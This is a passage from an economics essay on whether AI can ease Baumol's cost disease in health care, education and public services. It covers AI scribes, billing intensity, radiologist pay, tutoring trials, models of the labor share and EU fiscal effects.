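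An earlier generation of mammography software made screening more expensive. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, began paying $7 more for each mammogram that used the software. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74 percent of mammograms. The software had done well in controlled tests, but clinics that adopted it carried out 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

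### Less time on notes

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom were given a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes. They saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7 percent.

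At four of the five centers, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the others. But randomized trials have also found modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One product reduced time on notes by 9.5 percent, while the other had no clear effect. In another trial, summarized in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, clinicians saved about 22 minutes a day and felt less exhausted.

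Large totals can make the time saved by AI scribes look more impressive than it is. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that scribes saved one large medical group 15,000 hours in a year. The group used them 2.5 million times, so each use saved about 22 seconds on average.

The gains may grow as doctors use scribes more. Clinicians who used one for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes per eight hours and saw one more patient a week. Only 32 percent of those with a scribe used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

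A practice that sees 1.7 percent more patients with the same staff lowers its labor cost per visit by about 1.7 percent, before paying for the AI scribe. One year of 2 percent pay growth would more than offset that saving. Patients may not pay any less, because insurers generally pay for each visit. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that the average clinician with a scribe brought in another $167 a month at Medicare rates.

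The number of visits may also be the wrong measure of success. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary warning that hospitals could waste the benefit by filling the saved time with more appointments. If doctors are less exhausted and fewer quit, a hospital spends less on replacing them.

### Higher bills for the same care

American insurers usually pay a hospital a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses. A recorded complication can move the stay into a higher-paying category. AI billing software can search the patient's record for complications that staff left off the bill.

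In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) studied claims that hospitals sent to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They looked closely at anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. Recording this diagnosis on a claim can raise the payment to the hospital.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
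|---|---|---|
| Anemia on the bill, hospitals where it rose by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia on the bill, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |

One insurer audited a hospital system where anemia diagnoses had risen especially steeply and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the medical criteria. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that more intensive coding, without more care, caused about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, or about 1.8 percentage points.

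The researchers work for an insurers' data company, and hospitals dispute their interpretation. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), an analyst at the association of health care finance managers replies that doctors treat many cases of anemia with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not disprove the diagnosis. The table offers some support for this view, because the hospitals with the steepest rise began with about half the anemia rate of the others and may have been missing real cases. But that explains only the rise to about 8 percent, and their rates went well above that.

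The American Hospital Association says patients have become sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. This is weak evidence because the index is based on hospitals' billing codes, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients' health had not changed.

It is also unclear how much of the change AI caused. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from the timing, and they cite earlier studies in which coding became more intensive long before generative AI. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports a shift to higher-paying visits at six health systems with AI scribes and gives fuller documentation as the likely reason. Researchers at the University of Minnesota are just starting a nationwide study of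 how scribes affect spending.

Still, AI scribes seem to raise bills more than they raise the number of patients. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that a nine-hospital system in Virginia recorded 11 percent more billable units of physicians' work after adopting an AI scribe, while Rotenstein and colleagues found only a 1.7 percent increase in visits elsewhere. Axios describes a working group in which insurers and hospitals agree that coding has become more intensive but disagree about why.

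Insurers estimate the total at $2.3 billion over three years, which is small compared with the country's health care spending of about $5 trillion a year. Kim (2026), in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs*, reports that the consulting firm PwC ranked AI-assisted billing first among new pressures on medical costs for 2027. Labor and supplies still accounted for more of the increase. PwC based its report on input from actuaries at 27 health plans, according to AJMC (2026), so the ranking reflects insurers' views.

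Gale (2026) reports that insurers, too, use AI to audit claims and refuse payment. The hospital association complains that automated systems reduce payments without anyone looking at the medical record, which forces hospitals to appeal. Providers already spent $25.7 billion on settling claims in 2023, according to AHA's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025). AI may reduce the work on each claim but increase the number of disputes.

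Billing software can therefore save clerks' time and still make care more expensive, through a higher markup rather than the cost disease.

### Radiologists and the last human task

Danco expects that when AI automates most of a job, the part that still needs a person will command "a wildly high wage" and attract legal protection. The service can still become cheaper even if the hourly wage rises. Suppose a radiologist earns $400 an hour and reads 10 scans in that time. AI then does most of the reading, and the radiologist only checks and signs the reports, at 40 an hour. If the law requires the signature and radiologists are scarce, their pay might double to $800 an hour, but the cost of the radiologist's work on each scan would fall from $40 to $20.

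Pay rises in this example only while radiologists are scarce. If the number of scans only doubled, half as many radiologists could sign off on them all, and competition for the remaining work would push pay down. Danco quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculates that pay could rise until AI does 99 percent of a job and then collapse when it does the last 1 percent.

Radiology is a good test because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. That figure is uncertain because the survey included only about 177 radiologists (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A larger survey of physicians put the increase at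 6.6 percent (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*). Both increases exceed the rise of about 3 percent for physicians in general (AuntMinnie, *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*).

| American radiologists | Change |
|---|---|
| Average pay, 2025 | up 7–9% |
| Average pay, 2015 to 2025 | up 48% |
| Number of radiologists, 2014 to 2023 | up 17% |
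| Case loads, 2018 to early 2025 | up 25% |

The ten-year figure comes from Mousa. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so radiologists' real pay grew by only about a tenth. The figure for growth in the number of radiologists comes from the American College of Radiology (ACR). Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an economist who puts that growth at about 10 percent over ten years.

AI probably explains little of this. Only about half of radiologists used it in 2024, and a study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Halving that time would free 18 percent of their working hours, enough for about 22 percent more cases. Case loads have grown by more than that since 2018. The ACR also found that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 to 2.5 percent between 2014 and 2022. An ordinary shortage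 explains their rising pay better than Danco's theory.

The theory may become more relevant as AI improves, because rules already protect the final human task from automation. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* found that patients could not legally buy any of the ten AI radiology products it sampled at random.

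How much these rules limit AI's effect depends on how good the software is. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists," though the article disputes this. If Katz is right, changing the rules could quickly reduce both the cost of reading scans and radiologists' pay.

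A change in how employers calculate pay could have a similar effect. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast imaging specialist Wendie Berg points out that employers now pay breast radiologists mainly by units of work. If AI reads routine mammograms without a radiologist, radiologists lose those units. They keep the difficult cases, which take longer, so their pay may fall unless they earn more for each one.

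### A cheap tutor and a cheaper school

Baumol said that parents treat class size as a measure of quality, and they have some reason to. In Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, young children in classes of 13 to 17 did better on tests than those in classes of 22 to 25. Bigger classes make schooling cheaper, but they also make it worse unless something else replaces the attention each child loses.

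AI tutoring might make education cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. However, they were academically able adults, and the experiment covered only two lessons.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those given an ordinary one did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm but did not raise exam scores. The practice results alone would therefore have suggested a large productivity gain that did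 not exist.

AI can also help human tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 900 tutors and gave some of them a tool that suggested what to say next. Pupils of the tutors with the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and for the lowest-rated tutors' pupils, the gain was 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. A school could use it to get better results from the same staff, or to hire less experienced tutors for less money.

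None of these experiments tested whether a school could manage with fewer adults. A family that replaces a human tutor with AI may save a lot, just as recordings gave people a cheap way to hear music. But the school's costs stay the same as long as the child attends. Schools look after children while their parents work, and a seven-year-old who learns arithmetic from a tablet still needs an adult in the room. If many families left for a cheaper substitute, the cost per remaining pupil could rise, because the school would spread the cost of its building over fewer pupils.

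Colleges have more room to become cheaper because their students do not need supervision. Since 2014, Georgia Tech has offered an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000, a fraction of the price on campus. A university can sell a real degree at this price when thousands of students share the same lectures. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman and colleagues, 2019) found that the program mainly attracted people who would not otherwise have enrolled in a degree, so it put little pressure on the price of the campus version.

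AI could also save teachers time outside the classroom. In a 2024 trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, 259 science teachers planned lessons with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it spent 31 percent less time on planning, and reviewers saw no difference in the quality of their materials. They saved 25 minutes a week, less than 1 percent of a 50-hour week. A school with 40 such teachers would save about 17 hours a week, but the teachers would probably just finish work a little earlier, because the school could not employ fewer of them unless the others taught more lessons.

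### Where the savings go

Some rules set minimum staffing levels regardless of what software can do. California hospitals must have at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards, and Florida limits classes in the first years of school to 18 children. If AI did half of the nurses' paperwork, a California hospital already at the minimum would need just as many nurses. Patients might get better care, but the hospital's costs would not fall.

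Where an employer can reduce staff hours, who gains first depends on how insurers pay. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $10,000 for an operation that costs the hospital $9,500, and AI lowers that cost to $9,000. The hospital's margin doubles, and the patient's bill does not change. The insurer may demand a lower price when the contract is renewed, but it has little bargaining power if the town has only one hospital. Even if the insurer gets a lower price, patients benefit only if it lowers premiums.

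AI companies can also keep part of the saving. If an AI scribe saves a clinic $300 a month per doctor but costs $280, the clinic has only $20 left to put toward lower prices. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a supplier with market power charges fees that raise its customers' costs and keep their prices from falling as far as they otherwise would. They also find that capping only one kind of fee leads the supplier to raise another.

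Faster work can lead to more work instead of lower spending. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. Mousa reports that imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Some of the extra scans helped patients, but a family's insurance premium depends on the number of scans as well as the price of each.

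ACR warns that a shortage of technologists, who operate the scanners, increasingly limits how many scans a clinic can do. A hospital that reads scans faster may therefore have to compete harder for technologists and pay them more. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) describes similar limits from beds and staff in British health care, where productivity remained below its pre-pandemic level despite larger budgets.

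### Which changes would make each service cheaper

The table shows how the costs of a year of school and a hospital stay would change over ten years, after inflation. It assumes that pay makes up 80 percent of the school's costs and 56 percent of the hospital's, and that other costs rise only with inflation. Prices would change by the same percentages if markups stayed constant.

| Real pay | Staff hours per pupil or patient | School | Hospital |
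|---|---|---|---|
| up 20% | unchanged | up 16% | up 11% |
| up 20% | down 10% | up 6% | up 4% |
| up 20% | down 20% | down 3% | down 2% |
| unchanged | down 10% | down 8% | down 6% |
| down 10% | unchanged | down 8% | down 6% |
| down 10% | up 10% | down 1% | down 1% |

In the last row, schools and hospitals respond to lower pay by hiring more people. Pupils and patients then get more attention for about the same money.

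The first three rows are close to ordinary conditions, in which real pay grows by about 2 percent a year. To keep costs level when pay rises by 20 percent, staff hours have to fall by 17 percent, or about 1.8 percent a year. The extra visits that doctors handled with AI scribes would provide roughly one year's reduction. AI would have to produce another gain of that size every year, and employers would have to use each one to reduce staff hours per patient.

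Health care has more room for such gains because so much of its work takes place away from patients. The hospital association puts administrative spending at more than $1 trillion a year, about a fifth of all American health spending. If AI halved that and patients received the whole saving, health care would become about 10 percent cheaper. If real pay grew 2 percent a year, higher labor costs would cancel that saving in about nine years. Schools have less to automate outside the classroom, so they will probably keep getting more expensive unless teachers' pay lags behind pay in other jobs or parents accept larger classes.

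## Which services would still become dearer if AI could do most work

Employers give a task to a person because no machine can do it, because the law requires a person, or because the customer wants one. Productivity in services has grown slowly mostly for the first reason. If AI and robots could do almost any task as well as a person, the stagnant sector would shrink to the work that the law requires people to do or that customers want people to do.

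A government can repeal a rule that requires human labor, such as the one that radiologists sign reports, and the pressure to do so grows with what the rule costs patients. Customers' preference for human work is harder to remove, because the labor is then the product, as in Baumol's example of a concert. Better machines cannot give a human recital, though they may make people care less about whether a human is playing.

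Friis and Riley (2026), in *Performance or Principle*, asked Americans about 940 occupations to find out whether they resist AI because of its performance or on principle. The 2,357 respondents accepted automation in about 30 percent of occupations with current AI, and in 58 percent if AI became better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* Harvard's D3 research institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among the few occupations that respondents did not want automated however good the AI was. Respondents gave opinions and did not have to pay for any of these services.

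### A growing taste for people

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) predicts that rich countries will spend a growing share of their income on the "relational sector," meaning goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. Imas includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality in this sector, as well as art and crafts.

The argument depends on the income elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when income rises by one percent. AI makes ordinary goods cheap, which raises real incomes. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward things with a high income elasticity. Imas thinks relational services are among these, partly because people enjoy having what others cannot have, and that desire is hard to satisfy. The cost disease adds to this shift in spending by making these services relatively more expensive.

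In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In experiments by Imas and a colleague, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. Imas also cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services. But services include telephone companies and banks, so the estimate does not show that richer people want more human attention.

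The essay's main business example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee making, decided it had gone too far and hired more baristas. One company's change of strategy is weak evidence, and Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks still plans to use AI where it helps staff and customers.

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) used data on all consumer spending to confirm that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive products. By itself, this should have raised the labor share in the United States as the country grew richer. But the labor share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell, because companies replaced workers with cheaper equipment, which outweighed the effect of household spending.

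Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall and claims only that relational work, which already provides nearly 50 million jobs in the United States, will remain a substantial part of the economy. The economist Diane Coyle makes a similar forecast in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy. Every industry depends on electricity, yet generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way while human relationships become more valuable.

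### A floor under human work

Wong (2026) makes a more optimistic forecast for pay in *The Skill Content of AI*. Wong distinguishes "first-personal" skill, which people gain by living through situations, from skill that a system can learn from text and other records. A teacher uses first-personal skill to notice that a pupil has stopped listening. Wong's model assumes AI has no first-personal skill, because no training data contains the experience itself.

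What AI can do then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two skills within a task. Let d be the amount of recorded skill and h the amount of first-personal skill, and suppose both matter equally. With an elasticity of one half, output is

1/(0.5/d + 0.5/h)

In this case, output falls to zero as first-personal skill (h) falls to zero, however much recorded skill (d) there is. Wong's example is telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis, which takes both medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient. With an elasticity of two, an AI without first-personal skill still produces d/4, so it can match a person by having four times as much recorded skill. Answering a customer's question is an example, because a good answer makes up for a lack of empathy.

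However cheap computing becomes, tasks that need both skills still require people. As everything else becomes cheap, spending concentrates on these tasks, and since people have only so many hours to work, their pay rises. In Wong's main version, where these tasks make up half of the total, real pay for first-personal skill rises to 4.5 times its level before AI. Pay for other skills dips by 6 percent and then climbs to 3.3 times its old level. Pay rises more if these tasks are a smaller share of the total, because the rest of the economy produces more. The increase is 15-fold if they make up a quarter of all tasks, which Wong treats as an extreme case, and 2.6-fold if they make up 65 percent.

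These results require AI's first-personal skill to be exactly zero. If AI had a tenth of a person's skill, the formula would let it produce up to a fifth of a person's output. In the model, each task goes to whoever produces more per dollar, so AI would eventually take over these tasks too if computing became cheap enough. Wong assumes that the skill is zero and supports this with examples, including an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, a model from 2023, were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem that required interpreting an interview. A later system that learns from thousands of recorded therapy sessions, and from which patients recovered, might acquire a substitute for the skill that works well enough.

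### When computing can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption, that enough computing power can replicate any kind of work, including a therapist's, though possibly at great cost. Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a bottleneck because growth would stall without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality and crafts, is supplementary because the economy can keep growing with the same amount. As computing power grows, computers take on all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people.

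If AI could do most work, a worker's pay would depend on how much computing power they save. Suppose replicating an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $60 worth of goods. A hospital will pay a nurse up to $60 an hour, and competition pushes pay to that level. A musician whose work nobody automates must earn less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise someone would automate it.

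The labor share cannot exceed

computing needed to replicate all workers ÷ (that amount + all computing power)

If the two amounts are equal, labor receives at most 50 percent of income. That limit falls to 9 percent after computing power grows tenfold and to 1 percent after it grows a hundredfold. The nurse can earn $60 an hour throughout. If computers also do scientific research, pay keeps rising as technology improves, but output rises faster.

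In this economy, human care becomes more expensive relative to other things until computing can replace it at a competitive price. After that, the cost of computing sets the price of care, whether people or computers provide it, and the cost disease stops.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that the comparison is with an economy that has no automation, so workers could still lose as the economy moves from today's partial automation to full automation.

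They also doubt that computing can replace every worker. Sports fans pay to watch people struggle and win, so computing cannot do an athlete's job or cap an athlete's pay. Restrepo anticipates this objection for therapy, asking whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the combined skills of the world's best, was always available and knew the patient perfectly. This is a good argument about therapy, but it does not apply to sport.

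### Whether a mild preference is enough

Even a weak preference for people could in theory keep the labor share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, spending shifts toward people:

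| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 15% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Someone with a warehouse full of everything would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singing would take over the economy once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, but people have since invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are still less than 0.6 percent of American GDP. Time also limits demand for human performances, because people who spend an evening at a concert give up other activities they might enjoy more.

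Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, because care and education are already large sectors. But schools and nursing homes employ so many people largely because machines could not do the work, so their current size is weak evidence of how much customers would pay just to have a human involved.

| View | Price of human services relative to machine-made goods | Human pay | Labor share |
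|---|---|---|---|
| Imas | keeps rising | no firm prediction | may fall but stays substantial |
| Wong | keeps rising | rises several-fold | rises toward 100% |
| Restrepo | rises, then levels off | capped by the cost of computing | falls toward zero |
| Forethought | rises only where demand for people holds up | probably rises, but could collapse | falls toward zero |

### Music, childcare, therapy and tutoring

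Recordings took over most everyday listening, but concerts survived as an expensive extra. Therapy and tutoring could split in the same way, with a cheap AI version and an expensive human one. The price of an hour with a human tutor would then keep rising even as the average family spent less on tutoring.

Of the four services, tutoring is the most exposed to competition from AI, because parents mainly want their children to learn, and Kestin's trial suggests that an AI tutor can already teach some students well. Human tutors would still teach children who won't work without an adult beside them. How exposed therapy is depends on whether patients mostly want relief from their symptoms or another person to understand them.

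Childcare is the service most likely to keep getting more expensive. Small children need physical care, regulations set staffing levels, and many people object on principle to replacing the staff with AI. But parents buy much of it so they can work. If they lost their jobs to AI, more of them could look after their own children.

### What a preference is worth

A preference for human workers keeps them employed only if customers will pay the difference in price between human and AI work. Imas and another colleague asked people to bid for art prints. The bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-generated print, the increase was 21 percent.

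Suppose a buyer would value a print at $100 if many copies existed, whether a human or an AI made it. If only one copy exists, the human print is worth $144 to the buyer and the AI print $121. If the AI print sells for $5, the buyer gains $116 from it, and will choose the human print only if it costs less than $28. That would pay for about 40 minutes of work by an artist who charges $40 an hour.

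The preference for human work can also depend on the setting. Columbia Business School reports that people valued human-made art more when they compared it with art labeled as AI-made, but not when AI was not mentioned. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that AI-made creative goods substitute for human ones. These results may understate the preference for human carers, because people probably care more about who sits with a dying parent than about who made a print.

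The price gap between human and AI services would also grow. If an AI therapy session costs almost nothing and therapists' pay doubles, the extra cost of seeing a person roughly doubles too. Therapists would keep their clients only if the amount clients will pay for a person's presence rises as fast as therapists' pay, which is possible only for clients whose own incomes rise.

### Who would pay

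The 50 million relational jobs are nearly a third of American jobs. If about half of all other workers moved into this sector, the number of people in it would double. Some displaced office workers might begin to move much sooner. Relational workers' pay would depend on how much customers spent on their services. The table uses invented figures in which national income also doubles and relational workers receive 25 percent of it at the start.

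| Relational workers' share of national income | Total pay in the sector | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| rises to 40% | up 220% | up 60% |
| stays at 25% | up 100% | unchanged |
| falls to 10% | down 20% | down 60% |

In Wong's model, the share rises so much that pay increases even though everyone ends up doing human tasks. But the model has a single representative household, so it cannot show what happens when only some people own the machines.

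Workers can buy services from one another, but they also need food, housing and other things that machines produce. If workers own no machines, then as a group they can buy only as much from the owners as the owners buy from them. In a town where one household in a hundred owned all the machines, that household would have to hire the other ninety-nine, but its members would have limited time to enjoy lessons, massages and concerts. Trammell adds that some of the very rich prefer to compete over who owns the most, and that they will gradually come to own a larger share of wealth because they invest it instead of spending it on other people's work.

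## How AI could affect the cost of tax-funded services

If the owners of machines don't spend their income on teaching and nursing, a government can tax some of it to hire teachers and nurses. How many it can hire depends on how fast these services become more expensive and how much tax it collects on pay and profits.

Baumol set out his theory in a 1967 paper subtitled "The Anatomy of Urban Crisis," whose last sections are about American city budgets. Cities spent most of their money on schools, police, hospitals, social services and inspections, which all belong to the stagnant sector, so even reform mayors who cut waste faced rising costs.

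A city cannot keep raising its tax rates, because residents and companies can leave. Baumol feared a spiral in which well-off families moved to the suburbs, the city lost their taxes, conditions got worse and more families left. He also thought the harm from crowding rose roughly with the square of the population. If every driver delays every other driver, twice as many drivers lose four times as many hours in total. He concluded that cities could not solve the problem themselves and that this strengthened the case for federal money.

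### When tax rates have to rise

More expensive services don't automatically require higher tax rates, because rising pay also brings in more tax. Suppose a fifth of all workers provide tax-funded services, everyone earns the same wage, and that wage grows by 2 percent a year, in line with productivity in the rest of the economy. A 20 percent tax on pay covers the service workers' wages now and will still cover them in 30 years. By then, people will have 81 percent more goods but no more schooling or care.

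According to *The welfare state and Baumol's law* (Paldam 2009), public services shrink toward zero as a share of real output if the government holds the tax rate constant, and to hold that share constant, the government must keep raising the tax rate.

| What the government keeps constant | Tax rate after 30 years | Tax rate after 100 years | Services' share of output after 100 years, at starting prices |
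|---|---|---|---|
| The tax rate | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Services' share of output | 31% | 64% | 20% |

For the same reason, Andersen (2015), in *The Nordic welfare model and welfare services*, calls it a myth that growth makes a welfare state easier to finance. Growth raises tax revenue, but public employers have to match private pay to recruit staff, and benefits have to rise with pay to stop inequality from widening.

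In this argument, pay and the tax base grow together. AI could make them grow at different rates by raising profits and other income from capital much faster than pay.

### A budget with two kinds of income

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate what this would do to government budgets in the European Union. They start from an identity for the primary deficit, which leaves out interest on government debt:

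deficit = S − t₁L − t₂(1 − L) − t₃(1 − S) − other taxes, minus transfers and other spending

Here S is spending on public services, L is the labor share, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tax rates on pay, capital income and private consumption. All amounts are shares of value added, the value of what the economy produces. S covers education, health, social work, public administration and defense, but not pensions and other cash benefits.

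In 2023, tax-funded services accounted for 18.3 percent of value added in the EU, and employees' pay accounted for 51.9 percent. The tax rate was 37 percent on pay and 19.6 percent on capital income. At these rates, governments lose 17.4 cents in tax for each euro that moves from pay to capital income.

The model has a market sector and a public-service sector. As in Zeira's model of automation, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Each task accounts for an equal share of spending, and AI increases the number of tasks that machines can do. Both sectors pay the same wage, as in Baumol's model, and employers can rent any amount of equipment at a fixed world price.

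Because every task takes the same share of spending, the share of tasks that people do equals the share of value added that goes to pay. That share is 46 percent in the market sector and 78 percent in public services, so machines must do the other 54 and 22 percent of tasks. These figures are rough because capital income includes the earnings of self-employed people and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

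In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20 percent. Bastani and colleagues don't present this scenario as a forecast. For comparison, the share of corporate income that goes to workers fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

### Why the deficit can grow with the economy

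The effect on the deficit depends on how many services the government provides. It could adjust services to match the amount people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, or it could keep the number of school places and hospital treatments fixed.

| Change in the EU benchmark | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | up 12.3% | up 14.0% |
| Deficit, from spending on services | up 0.09 points | down 2.45 points |
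| Deficit, from income moving to capital | up 0.79 points | up 0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | up 0.87 points | down 1.54 points |

The points are percentages of value added. The spending row includes the effect on consumption tax, and the small difference in the first column is due to rounding.

The Baumol effect raises spending on public services by less than a tenth of a percentage point as a share of the economy. Pay rises by 2.8 percent, which makes public services 1.5 percent more expensive relative to market goods, but people respond by choosing slightly fewer services than they otherwise would.

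Most of the shortfall comes from the tax base. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points, which lowers tax revenue relative to the economy by roughly 0.79 points (4.5 times 17.4 percent). Revenue still grows, but more slowly than the economy, while spending on services grows slightly faster than the economy. The resulting gap is about two-thirds as large as the rise in spending that the European Commission expects from aging populations between 2022 and 2070.

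The Baumol effect is small here partly because pay rises so little, but it can be much larger over decades of ordinary wage growth. In *Growth of public consumption in Austria*, Köppl-Turyna, Kucsera and Neck (2017) studied public spending since the 1940s and found that demand for public services responds only weakly to their price. They estimate that public consumption would be about 16 percent of GDP instead of 20 if these services had not become relatively more expensive.

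If the amount of public services follows demand, automating them faster does not close the budget gap. The deficit rises by 0.83 points with no automation in public services and by 0.92 points with as much automation as in the market sector. Automation makes the services cheaper, but in this model it leaves pay unchanged, so all the extra income goes to capital. Demand for services also rises as the economy grows. If the amount of services stays fixed instead, more automation in schools and hospitals improves the budget.

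AI that helps teachers or doctors without replacing them has a better effect, because it makes services cheaper without moving income from pay to capital. The deficit therefore falls under both rules.

Countries with a larger gap between the two tax rates lose more. In Slovakia, where the gap is 29 percentage points, the deficit rises by 1.43 points if services follow demand. In the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, the deficit rises by about 0.4. The ranking depends on how much of self-employed people's income counts as pay. If two-thirds does, Greece falls from second place to twenty-third.

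### Who supplies the machines

Pay rises in the benchmark because employers can get more equipment without driving up its price. Moving 5 of every 100 tasks to cheaper machines lowers a company's costs by a little over 1 percent. Companies then compete for workers until higher pay uses up the saving. Pay is now only 41 percent of their costs, so it has to rise by 2.8 percent to offset the saving. The amount of capital grows by 23 percent.

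If the amount of capital cannot grow, companies compete for the existing equipment, and its rental price rises by about 9 percent, which removes most of the saving from automation. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and pay falls by 9 or 10 percent. Output grows by only 0.6 percent.

Public services then become about 6 percent cheaper relative to market goods, reversing the cost disease. The deficit still rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand, because the government loses more in tax on pay than it saves on services.

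Bastani and colleagues suggest treating the case without new capital as the short run and the benchmark as the long run. Even in the long run, the benchmark may understate the cost of equipment, because automation in many countries at once could raise its world price.

How much residents gain from AI also depends on who owns it. Many of the AI systems that Europeans use could belong to companies outside the EU. If foreign investors finance all the new capital, its income goes abroad, and residents gain only through higher pay.

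| Source of capital | Change in pay | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, as much as companies want | up 2.8% | up 0.87 points | down 1.54 points |
| No new capital | down 9–10% | up 0.47 | down 0.34 |
| Foreign investors, taxed where they live | up 2.8% | up 2.9 | up 2.9 |
| Foreign investors, taxed where the capital is used | up 2.8% | up 0.8 | up 0.2 |

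Foreign owners don't pay local consumption tax on what they spend in their own countries. If countries tax capital income where the owner lives, the country where the machines are located loses that tax too. The 2.9-point figure may be too high because it is based on pensions and the rest of the budget growing as fast as domestic output, even though residents' own income grows much more slowly.

All these results assume full employment. If automation left people out of work, governments would collect less tax on pay and spend more on benefits.

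### Whether the welfare state is sustainable

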